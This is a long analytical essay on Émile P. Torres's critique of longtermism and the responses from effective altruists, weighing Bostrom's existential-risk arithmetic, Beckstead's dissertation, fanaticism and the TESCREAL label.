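# Émile P. Torres's essay "Against longtermism" and the replies of effective altruists

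## Longtermism and the origin of the essay

"Against longtermism" is an essay by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, which the magazine Aeon published on 19 October 2021 under the name Phil Torres. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the most pressing moral tasks of our time. Torres had once defended it, but by 2021 they thought it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today", and wrote the essay to explain why. Many of the people who replied belonged to effective altruism, the movement in which longtermism took shape.

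### From mosquito nets to the far future

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it around 2009. It first focused on poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms, as Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* recounts. Her history is hostile to the movement but fair on this point. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective.

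The movement's standard example is the insecticide-treated mosquito net. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) put the cost of saving a life with these nets at about $4,000, so $100 saves an expected 0.025 lives. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand people is worth the same as saving ten people for certain.

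Longtermism adds three premises: future people matter as much as present ones, there could be a great many of them, and what we do now can predictably make their lives better or worse. The moderate form of the view has few shocking implications. A government that pays extra today so that its nuclear waste won't poison anyone five thousand years from now acts as a longtermist would want, and it can still spend most of its budget on the living.

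Strong longtermism, a much more demanding view, holds that effects on the far future matter most in our most important choices. Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford, and MacAskill have in mind choices such as how a society spends its money or which career a person takes up. By the far future they mean roughly everything more than a century away. They argue that in these choices, any option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

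To compare nets with anything else they need a measure of value, and for the sake of the calculation they assume total utilitarianism. This is the moral theory on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, however it is distributed. Ten billion happy people are twice as good as five billion equally happy ones, so bringing more happy people into existence counts as an improvement in its own right. (Greaves and MacAskill argue later in the paper that their conclusion survives without this assumption.)

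Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the calculation with asteroids. The chance that an object more than ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. They suppose that such an impact would have a 1% chance of ending the human species, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Together, these figures imply that a complete search of the sky, costing at most $1.2 billion, would lower the risk of extinction by about three parts in a trillion. The value of the search depends on the number of future beings. With 10²⁴, their main estimate, each $100 would save 300,000 lives. With 10¹⁸, it would save 0.3 of a life, still twelve times what it would save if spent on bed nets. With 10¹⁴, roughly the number if humanity stays on Earth and never creates conscious software, it would save 0.00003 of a life, far less than if spent on bed nets.

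Whether spending on asteroids beats bed nets therefore depends almost entirely on how many future people one assumes, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge. They also estimate the value of spending on pandemics and on AI safety. Of the three, only AI safety beats nets even on the smallest estimate of the future population, at 100 lives per $100, but they concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion, well spent, would avert one such catastrophe in a hundred. A reader who distrusts those two guesses has a reason, independent of Torres's essay, to resist strong longtermism.

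### Existential risk and the Future of Humanity Institute

The threats in these examples are existential risks: risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. The theft of a car is personal and endurable. A genocide that wipes out a people is local and terminal. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be global but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom added that endurable does not mean acceptable. He classed as existential only risks that are both global and terminal.

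Extinction is the obvious way for humanity to lose its potential, meaning the good that the future could hold. Humanity would also lose it by surviving but staying stuck forever at a low level. The two sides dispute whether that good must include posthumans and the settlement of space.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) borrows an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why human extinction would be so much worse than a catastrophe that some people survive. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between the first two, but Parfit thought it was between the last two, because only extinction rules out all future human history. Bostrom estimated that if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at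 least 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Torres's essay is largely a reaction to claims like this.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which gave these ideas an institutional base. Ord worked there while he wrote *The Precipice* (2020), which brought existential risk to a general audience. The other founding text that Torres relies on is Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation, whose main claim is that what matters most is to do what is best for humanity's trajectory over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. Greaves and MacAskill also name Bostrom and Beckstead as forerunners, so Torres did not invent this lineage.

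The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The university, in its own statement, mentioned only a regular review of research structures. Bostrom told the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), that the reason he heard was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. He had asked whether the closure was connected to a racist email he sent in 1996, which Torres found and for which Bostrom apologised in 2023. The university said it was not, and had already closed an investigation in his favour. Former staff whom Ough interviewed blamed years of friction over paperwork and hiring, and at least one partly blamed the institute itself.

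### The essay's evidence of influence

Torres wrote in 2021, before all this, about a movement on the rise. They cited $46 billion in committed funding for effective altruism, as well as money from Elon Musk for Bostrom's institute and from the investor Peter Thiel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of superintelligent machines. They also noted that Ord had advised the World Health Organization and the UK Prime Minister's Office, among others, and that Jason Matheny, once a research assistant at Bostrom's institute, had become a technology adviser in President Biden's White House.

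The connections are real. Ough confirms Musk's gift and adds that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly in 2021. The $46 billion was a total for all of effective altruism, including work such as providing mosquito nets, and it counted fortunes that their owners had promised but not yet given, among them the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's. Crary puts the money that groups in the movement were actually directing at a little over $400 million a year, about a hundredth of that total. That is still a great deal for a philosophical movement barely a decade old. Torres's list shows more clearly that longtermists had access to governments as advisers than that they changed any policy.

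### Torres before Aeon

Torres came to the subject as an insider. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank where Torres was an affiliate scholar, announced Torres's first book on existential risk, *The End*, in *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016). *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* followed in 2017. Torres is referring to this second book when they tell Aeon's readers that they defended the general idea four years earlier. In it they argued that avoiding an existential catastrophe should be "among our highest moral priorities". Because the claim says only "among", one can accept it without being a strong longtermist.

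Steven Umbrello's review in the journal Futures, *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2018), was favorable. Umbrello recommended the book as an introduction for students and praised its attention to what Torres called agential risk. Torres's point was that a dangerous technology usually does harm only when somebody uses it, through malice or by mistake. Umbrello's only serious complaint was that Torres used the word "posthuman" loosely. He belonged to the same think tank as Torres, so he was a friendly reader.

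By early 2021 Torres had turned against longtermism. They announced a short book criticizing it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post with the same title as the book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* The phrase comes from a 2002 paper in which Bostrom wrote that the world wars, the great epidemics and other disasters, though tragic for the people they struck, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for humankind as a whole. His reason was that they had not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness or determined the fate of the species. Torres argued that a view on which such disasters are mere ripples has all the ideological ingredients needed to justify genocide.

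Forum readers had trouble working out what Torres was attacking. One of them, AlexHT, could not tell whether it was longtermism, Bostrom, utilitarianism or any morality that judges acts by their consequences. Torres answered that the target was "Bostromism", the connected moral claims in Bostrom's work. Its two main ingredients were total utilitarianism and transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, or ought to do so. This answer allowed effective altruists to distinguish longtermism from Bostrom's version of it, and they have done so ever since. Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, accepted many of the criticisms of Bostrom but replied that newer statements of the view, especially Ord's, do not face the same problems.

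Torres replied that today's leading longtermists learned longtermism from Bostrom. That argument is weak on its own, since people often improve on what their teachers taught them. Another commenter on the forum made a better case for Torres, arguing that a critic may fairly criticize a movement for a belief most of its members hold, even if the official definition leaves it out. Otherwise any movement could escape criticism by defining itself carefully. This argument depends on whether most longtermists do hold Bostrom's beliefs, and neither side in the thread had a survey on that. Torres's own scholarship complicates the picture a little, because it separates two waves of research that the term "Bostromism" combines. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the study of existential risk by SJ Beard and Torres, describes a transhumanist first wave and a longtermist second wave as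 distinct research paradigms.

In July 2021, Current Affairs published the first magazine version of the case, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*. Torres began with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to Bostrom's institute, that climate change is not an existential risk unless it runs away, and traced this view to the literature on existential risk. Torres holds that people deserve equal concern whenever they live, and that we should make sacrifices for those who will suffer from climate change centuries from now. Torres called this long-term thinking and distinguished it from longtermism, a distinction that many later summaries drop, and told readers to care about the long term without becoming longtermists. A defender of the moderate view could reasonably ask what Torres still disagrees with, and the answer has to be the strong view and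 the particular future that Bostrom's "potential" implies.

Torres later explained the change of mind in a 2023 article for the New Statesman. While studying utopian movements that had turned violent, they repeatedly found a vision of a future with boundless value and a habit of letting ends justify means. They then saw both in longtermism. The resemblance can show only that longtermism has these two features, not that it will lead to violence, since many movements with similar hopes and reasoning have never hurt anyone.

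### Ramsey and the potential of a species

Three months after the Current Affairs article, Torres introduced the argument to Aeon's readers in a new way, using the death of Frank Ramsey. Ramsey was a Cambridge philosopher, mathematician and economist whom his contemporaries ranked among the finest minds of their generation. He died in January 1930, aged 26. Torres distinguishes between two losses. Ramsey lost the rest of his life, with its friendships and pleasures, and the world lost the work he would have done. People mean the second loss when they say that a gifted person never fulfilled their potential.

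On Torres's reading, longtermists extend the second loss from the person to the species. They hold that humanity has a potential of its own, beyond the potentials of the individuals in it, and that wasting it, as Ramsey's early death wasted his, would be a moral catastrophe on a cosmic scale. Torres thinks the analogy is flawed. One difficulty is that people survived Ramsey to miss his work, whereas nobody would survive human extinction to miss anything. Total utilitarians reply that the happy lives that never happen are themselves a loss, even if nobody is there to feel it. Much of the dispute depends on whether one accepts that reply.

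The analogy between humanity and a person with potential fits Bostrom and Ord better than it fits the most careful version of strong longtermism, that of Greaves and MacAskill. Bostrom's definition of existential risk attributes a potential to intelligent life itself. Greaves and MacAskill also compare humanity to an imprudent teenager whose choices now will shape the rest of a long life, but in their paper the comparison is only an illustration. Their argument depends on the number of lives at stake and would work equally well without the idea that a species has a potential.

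Torres argues that people who put humanity's potential above everything else become more likely to accept, or even cause, terrible harm to people alive now. Torres also argues that fulfilling this potential requires ever more powerful technology, so longtermism adds to the extinction risks it was meant to reduce.

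## Does longtermism excuse harm to people alive now?

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, published in December 2021 by Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, is the most detailed reply to Torres's charge that longtermism endangers people alive now. Balwit accused Torres of quoting selectively and of treating philosophers' thought experiments as practical advice. Torres answered a few weeks later with "A Harmful Idea", a post on the site LessWrong that reprints Balwit's text and comments on it almost paragraph by paragraph. The post stops about halfway through, before her section on whether longtermism could justify serious harm.

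### Disasters that humanity would survive

Besides the "mere ripples" passage, Torres quoted a similar line from a later paper, *The Future of Humanity*, in which Bostrom (2009) described a recoverable collapse of civilization as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

Balwit objected, correctly, that Torres had left out the next sentence. Bostrom goes on to say that an existential catastrophe differs in kind from such a collapse, but that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". He was not dismissing billions of deaths, though anyone who reads only the line about a misstep will think he was.

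Torres replied that the words "unimaginably bad" have almost no influence on Bostrom's thinking, while "existential risk" has a great deal. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives this some support. In its graph of world population, the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust are barely visible, and Bostrom warns altruists not to waste their efforts on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The paper's central rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He offers this only as a rule of thumb and grants that other moral ends exist. If the rule is applied strictly, though, a survivable disaster matters only through its effect on existential risk.

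Torres's main example is climate change. "Against longtermism" says that warming will make island nations disappear, set off mass migration and kill millions of people, yet longtermists mostly decline to call it an existential risk. Balwit answered that longtermists do care about climate change. They disagree about whether it could end civilization for good. Those who think it couldn't are applying the definition of existential risk, and they can do so without excusing the harm climate change does.

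Torres denied having said that longtermists don't care at all, and tentatively agreed that climate change probably isn't existential in Bostrom's sense. They objected that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve in the same class as a future in which humanity lives well, at roughly today's level of technology, for 800 million years. Torres reads Bostrom correctly here, since Bostrom wrote in 2013 that permanent stagnation is comparable in seriousness to extinction.

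The 2009 paper also contains better evidence for Torres than the line about a misstep. Bostrom cites the Stern Review, a British government report, which put the cost of unchecked warming at the equivalent of a permanent 5–20% cut in consumption per person. He calls this a huge harm in absolute terms and says it might well justify policies to limit warming. But he notes that world output per person rose by about 860% in the twentieth century, and concludes that other influences on growth will completely swamp the economic effects of warming. That may be true on average, but the people who lose most from warming, such as those whose islands are submerged, need not be the people who gain most from growth.

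### Lives in rich and poor countries

A passage in Beckstead's dissertation has damaged longtermism's reputation more than any other. He wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so he expected saving lives there to benefit later generations more. Torres argued in Current Affairs that such reasoning could support white supremacy.

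Balwit replied that Torres had built this accusation on three sentences from a 198-page thesis. She wrote that Beckstead thinks all these lives have the same value in themselves, and that his ranking concerns only their knock-on effects. She added that other things are not equal, since a donation goes much further in a poor country. While writing the thesis on a graduate income of about $20,000 a year, Beckstead himself gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty, and he founded the first American group of Giving What We Can.

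Torres said they were criticizing the idea, not the man, and praised the donations. They added that the passage follows from the thesis's main argument, so its brevity is no defense. That seems right, because if the far future matters most and some people can influence it more than others, some lives will be more useful to save.

Torres's 2021 quotation omitted one sentence from the middle of the passage. In that sentence, Beckstead says that by ordinary enlightened humanitarian standards, saving lives in rich countries and saving lives in poor ones are about equally important. It shows that he started from equality and knew he was departing from it. Including the sentence does not soften his conclusion and may make it starker. Torres restored it when quoting the passage in Salon in 2022.

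The charge of white supremacy is harder to defend than the rest. Beckstead ranks countries by productivity and says nothing about race, so the charge holds only if the term covers any ranking that in practice favors mostly white populations. Ranking people by how much saving them would help others is not always offensive. Many countries vaccinated nurses early against Covid because nurses would go on to save others. But the nurses' patients benefit within weeks, whereas Beckstead's example gives the poor lower priority for the sake of descendants whom nobody alive today will meet. His ranking also favors rich countries regardless of how they became rich.

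### Bostrom's sum

Torres's most striking evidence is Bostrom's estimate, in a 2013 paper, that an advanced civilization could run at least 10⁵⁴ years of human experience on computers. Torres writes of 10⁵⁴ people, but the figure counts years of life, which Bostrom converts to 10⁵² lives of a century each.

He then supposes that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, and asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. A billionth is 10⁻⁹ and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction is 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is therefore:

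10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

Bostrom says that the reduction in existential risk is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own figures give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times as many. With Torres's 10⁵⁴ people, the result would be 10³², a trillion times what Bostrom states.

An error of that size makes no difference to the argument, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Doubting the population estimate doesn't help much, because the chance that it is right would have to be below 10⁻²³ for the same tiny reduction in risk to be worth less than a billion lives. A critic does better to attack the assumptions. Bostrom counts lives as a total utilitarian would, so creating a life is worth as much as saving one. The calculation also assumes that somebody could tell an action that lowers the risk by 10⁻²⁰ from one that raises it by as much, which seems hopeless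 in practice.

Another of its features, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that a tiny chance of an enormous good outweighs a large good that is certain. Balwit said that several longtermist papers treat fanaticism as a serious problem, while Torres had cited only a paper that defends it. She added that Bostrom was among the first longtermists to warn against acting on expected value alone. Torres thinks the problem is worse than longtermists admit. Some physicists speculate that our descendants could escape into a neighboring universe, perhaps repeatedly. If there is any chance of this, the expected number of future people is infinite, and expected value can no longer be used to rank one way of reducing the risk above another.

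In the most important of the disputed quotations, Torres quoted Bostrom in Aeon as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". The sentence comes from a 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying space settlement, and it begins "For standard utilitarians", which limits who the claim applies to. Bostrom goes on to say that a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway should find existential risk very important but not completely dominating, if nobody alive today will live to enjoy the settlement of space. Torres restored the missing words in the Salon article.

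Even with those words restored, Bostrom's argument applies to many people besides utilitarians. In 2003 he wrote that non-utilitarians should also oppose the waste of potential lives if enough of what they value adds up across people. In 2013 he recommended maxipok to anyone who acts from impersonal concern for humankind. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, quotes the 2003 line with its qualifier but still describes an exclusive focus on existential risk as the view Bostrom suggested. Bostrom isn't a consequentialist, so Balwit can fairly say that he was exploring what follows from a theory he doesn't hold. Torres could reasonably reply that they were criticizing the view Bostrom set out, regardless of who holds it.

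### Surveillance, war and the bombing of Germany

If a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than billions of lives, killing people to achieve it could seem justified. Torres points out that Bostrom has seriously considered global surveillance as a safeguard in a world where almost anyone could build a weapon of mass destruction, and that Bostrom's 2002 paper allows for pre-emptive force. Balwit wrote a section on surveillance and pre-emptive war but cut it to save space. Belfield answered the point about surveillance, arguing that it fails a cost-benefit test because the main threats come from states and large companies.

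Torres's Aeon essay uses an example from *Here Be Dragons*, a book by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In the example, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity with it. Nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström wrote that a president who took Bostrom's argument to heart might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

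Even with Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of ten billion lives, far more than Germany's population of a little over 80 million. But the president would also have to assume that the attack had no other effects. A nuclear assault on a large country could start a wider war, and a similar threat could later arise in another country, such as France. Balwit makes a general version of this reply, that longtermism doesn't recommend actions that would damage the long-term future.

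According to Balwit, Häggström resents Torres's use of the passage because it makes him look like an opponent of longtermism, which he supports. The complaint is only partly fair, since Torres did tell Aeon's readers that Häggström, "perplexingly", tends otherwise to speak well of longtermism. Balwit takes the passage as a sign that longtermists are alert to the danger, but it also suggests that the danger is real enough to worry one of them.

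She also reassures readers that longtermists tend to want to reduce suffering, that many are vegetarian or vegan, and that their organizations publish warnings against doing harm for the sake of good ends. But she concedes that it is an open question whether longtermism is more prone to abuse than other ideologies. The character of longtermists in 2021 is weak evidence about who might take up the idea later, and it looked weaker still after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried.

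Balwit's best argument appeals to moral uncertainty. Nobody knows which moral theory is correct, so a careful person gives some weight to several of them, including those that forbid killing innocent people. Whether this restrains anyone depends on how they combine the theories. In the discussion under Balwit's post, a defender of longtermism noted that some methods let total utilitarianism determine what to do even for people who think it is probably false, because so much is at stake if it is true. With those methods, moral uncertainty makes the problem worse. To avoid the conclusion of Häggström's example, a longtermist needs a method that doesn't let large numbers override a prohibition.

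### Bad conclusions and lucky facts

Much of the disagreement is about what a moral theory is for. Balwit says that longtermists are asking where the next dollar or researcher would do the most good, not how society should divide all its resources. By her figures, philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to climate work, and governments and businesses hundreds of billions, while nuclear security had no major funder. She believes that almost all longtermists think the world should spend far more on the climate. A person can hold that view and still give their own money to another cause.

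Torres replies that this makes the decent conclusion depend on facts that could change. Longtermists help the poor because donations happen to go further in poor countries, and they can leave climate change to others because others happen to be funding that work. Torres compares this to a theory that implies we should kill babies unless there is some practical reason not to. Torres argues that such a theory is wrong even if it never leads anyone to kill a baby.

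The comparison is powerful, but it doesn't fully support Torres's conclusion. Almost any theory that gives weight to consequences implies that we should do something dreadful in a strange enough case, but people who hold such theories usually accept limits on what may be done to others. Bostrom leaves room for such limits when he says that maxipok isn't absolute. Torres's objection does apply to anyone who thinks only the sum matters morally. It also gives longtermists a reason to state their limits as part of the theory, where readers with power will see them.

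In another of Torres's examples, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, set to kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. If only total wellbeing counts, and the totals are the same, then Joey and Suzy have done equal wrong, and we may use any means to stop Suzy that we may use to stop Joey. Torres says that many theories would permit torturing Joey, under conditions that virtually never hold in real life, but that torturing Suzy could never be permissible. Torres is concerned about future people but denies that someone who will never exist can be a victim.

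Some effective altruists took this seriously. A commenter on Balwit's post described the claim that saving a life is obviously more important than creating one as a very strong objection, and suggested that longtermists overlooked it because they were bored with it or put off by Torres's tone. Another replied that longtermism isn't committed to total utilitarianism, and that every theory about creating people has implausible implications. Both points are true, but the usual longtermist case for preventing extinction rests on the value of lives that would otherwise never exist, so most longtermists have to answer the objection even if they aren't utilitarians.

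Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work on poverty helped inspire effective altruism, also partly agreed with Torres. He credited Torres with showing that longtermism can shrink every problem short of extinction "to almost nothing" and supply "a rationale for doing almost anything" to help humanity survive and spread beyond Earth. Years earlier, in *The Most Good You Can Do*, he had said it was harsh of Bostrom to describe altruists as frittering away resources on feel-good projects, since these could include helping the global poor. Singer's agreement matters because it can't be attributed to a dislike of utilitarian reasoning. But he warns only about what longtermism can be used to justify, and doesn't say that longtermists are planning atrocities.

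### Money and public concern

Effective altruists' spending gives a rough test of whether longtermism was crowding out help for people alive now. Balwit put spending on longtermist causes at about $200 million a year in 2021, roughly half of Crary's figure for the whole movement. The two figures may not cover quite the same things, but they suggest that the other half went to poverty, animals and other work. Torres believed the balance was moving away from poverty, but as evidence offered only one name and some statistics recalled from memory.

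Giving a half share to people alive now is hardly indifference to them, but a larger share could save more of them. At $4,000 per life, $200 million a year spent on mosquito nets would save 50,000 people a year. Some of the donors might never have paid for nets, and some longtermist work, such as preventing pandemics, also protects people alive now. Even so, effective altruists were choosing between present and future people when they allocated this money.

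The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion about AI. Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

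The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

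In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement, found no such drop. On balance, a few frightening headlines don't seem to make the public care less about present harms. But Torres's charge is about people who have adopted a whole moral theory and decide where money goes, and we can't learn much about them from an experiment with headlines.

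## Does longtermism aim at a posthuman future? The essay's second charge and the TESCREAL label

Torres's second charge is about what longtermists want the future to contain. In "Against longtermism", Torres says that humanity's "potential" has three components: transhumanism, the settlement of space and a moral view close to total utilitarianism. They then argue that people who pursue this potential will probably destroy it:

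1. Humanity fulfills its potential only by becoming posthuman, spreading through space and creating huge numbers of happy lives.
2. This takes far more advanced technology than we have, so failing to develop that technology would itself be an existential catastrophe.
3. But technology is the main source of existential risk. Ord puts the total risk this century at about one in six, and almost none of it comes from natural causes such as asteroids.
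4. So longtermists have to keep building the things most likely to ruin the future they care about.

An employee of Bostrom's institute objected in *Remarks about longtermism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Torres started by treating one brand of technological utopianism as longtermism itself. The employee did not seriously dispute the logic that followed.

### What "potential" includes

Torres relies on two quotations for the transhumanist component. Bostrom said in 2012 that permanently ruling out the transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy" and give up most of our potential.

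Balwit replied by pointing to the words "permanent" and "forever". On her reading, Bostrom and Ord want future people to be free to change themselves, and neither says that they must. She added that longtermists agree much more about what to avoid than about what to aim for, and that transhumanism is, in her experience, a fringe view among them. Ord proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible.

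Belfield had already made much the same reply to Torres's short book, in defense of newer versions of longtermism such as Ord's. If humanity decided, after reflection, never to become posthuman or leave Earth, he wrote, longtermists would not necessarily see that as destroying its potential.

This answer works only for some longtermists. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a humanity that stayed on Earth and never became digital would have 10¹⁴ lives ahead of it instead of 10²⁴, one ten-billionth as many. A strict total utilitarian would have to call that choice, however free and well considered, almost as bad as extinction. A longtermist who sincerely leaves the decision to future people has to care about something besides total wellbeing, such as self-determination. Balwit, who isn't a utilitarian, can give this answer consistently.

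*Remarks about longtermism* argues for a minimal definition with a deliberately silly example. Someone who cares only that exactly one jar of Marmite exists can still agree that the effect of our actions on the far future matters most, because there are many more years ahead in which the number of jars could be wrong. So longtermism by itself implies nothing about posthumans. The post also points out that MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" only in 2017, years after the Bostrom papers that Torres quotes.

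All of that is true of the definition, but the definition doesn't explain why people fund longtermist institutes. The same post concedes that early and well-known proponents may have over-emphasized the utopian vision. Torres described those proponents' hopes fairly accurately, but was wrong to present them as what every longtermist means by "potential".

### A trillion poor lives or a billion good ones

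Torres illustrates the utilitarian component with two imaginary populations. One has a billion people, each with a life of value 999. The other has a trillion people, each with a life of value 1, barely worth living. The totals are 999 billion and a trillion, so total utilitarianism ranks the second population higher, by about a tenth of one percent. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

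The example shows that, on this theory, enough extra people can make up for almost any loss in how well each person lives. That helps explain why a total utilitarian might want to fill space with digital minds, but it doesn't show that longtermists want a trillion miserable people. Transhumanists mostly want future lives to be better than ours, as Balwit says, so the first and third components of Torres's "potential" can conflict.

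Balwit also replied that we will never face such a choice. This is rather weak, because a society choosing between a larger population and a higher standard of living faces a mild version of it. Her other reply, that every theory about the value of populations has implications most people find absurd, is much stronger. For example, judging a population by its average wellbeing gives the answer Torres wants, but it also implies that adding people in slightly milder agony improves a world where everyone is in agony. Torres's example still gives us a reason to doubt total utilitarianism.

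### Is longtermism self-defeating?

Balwit accepted that technology is more likely to cause our extinction than to save us from it, and said that many longtermists would agree. But Balwit argued that they cannot stop technological progress on their own, and that if they campaigned to halt all innovation, they would probably fail and lose their chance to influence the companies building AI. They prefer "differential technological development", which speeds up protective technologies, such as better vaccines, and slows down dangerous ones. Belfield defended the same policy, but granted that people may reasonably question its main assumption, that technological progress as a whole is very hard to stop.

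The charge of self-defeat also has a problem. Suppose that halting technology forever would safely give us 10¹⁴ lives on Earth, and that continuing to develop it would lead to either 10²⁴ lives or extinction. Someone who maximizes the expected number of lives should continue as long as the chance of success is greater than one in ten billion. This conclusion is frightening but not self-defeating, so Torres would have done better to accuse strong longtermists of recklessness.

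Even that accusation applies only if the choice is between continuing and stopping forever, not if the alternative is a delay. In his 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying space settlement, Bostrom calculated that for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the galaxies will last for billions of years and a late start loses very little. On these assumptions, a longtermist should want to develop dangerous technology slowly and be willing to wait a very long time for it to become safe.

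### Who wants to slow AI down?

Torres wrote in 2021 that longtermists see "more technological development" as the only way forward. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Torres counts as a longtermist organization, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The signers included Elon Musk, who had called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", and many people with no particular tie to longtermism, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

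Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, went further and called for an indefinite halt. He is harder to classify. He expects AI built under present conditions to kill everyone on Earth, which someone could want to prevent without caring about the far future. But when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent it, he answered that if enough survived to sustain the species, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". That does sound like a longtermist's reply, and Torres quotes it in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

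So the claim that longtermists can only recommend more technology turned out to be false for AI, the technology that worries them most. It was closer to the truth in 2021, when Balwit herself wrote that longtermists typically did not advocate a general pause. Torres could still say that Yudkowsky wants to stop AI in order to reach the stars, so the pause would serve the same goal.

Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, the writer Ozy Brennan asks how anyone would enforce it. Torres criticized Yudkowsky for proposing a treaty that would allow military strikes on data centers, even at some risk of nuclear war, but Brennan doubts that a moratorium could work without some threat of force. Sanctions and chip controls might achieve a good deal before any threat of force, but a permanent worldwide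 ban would need a way to deal with a nuclear power that refused to comply, and Brennan is right to ask Torres for one.

### Seven ideologies under one name

By 2023 Torres was criticizing longtermism as part of a larger group of movements. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the research institute DAIR, were writing a paper on why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task. They kept having to list the same seven movements, so Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

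Four of these terms are new to this report. Extropianism was the first organized form of transhumanism, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians expect technological progress to become so fast that we can no longer understand it, perhaps because AI starts improving itself. Cosmists look forward to uploading minds and eventually to engineering spacetime. Rationalism, in this sense, is the community that grew up around LessWrong, a site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better.

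Torres gives several reasons for treating the seven movements as one bundle. The later movements grew out of the earlier ones, and often the same people shaped more than one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for instance, both took part in the Extropian movement. The movements' members also mix, and many believe they are saving the world. Above all, Torres says, the movements share a vision of a future in which advanced technology brings abundance, immortality and a vast civilization among the stars.

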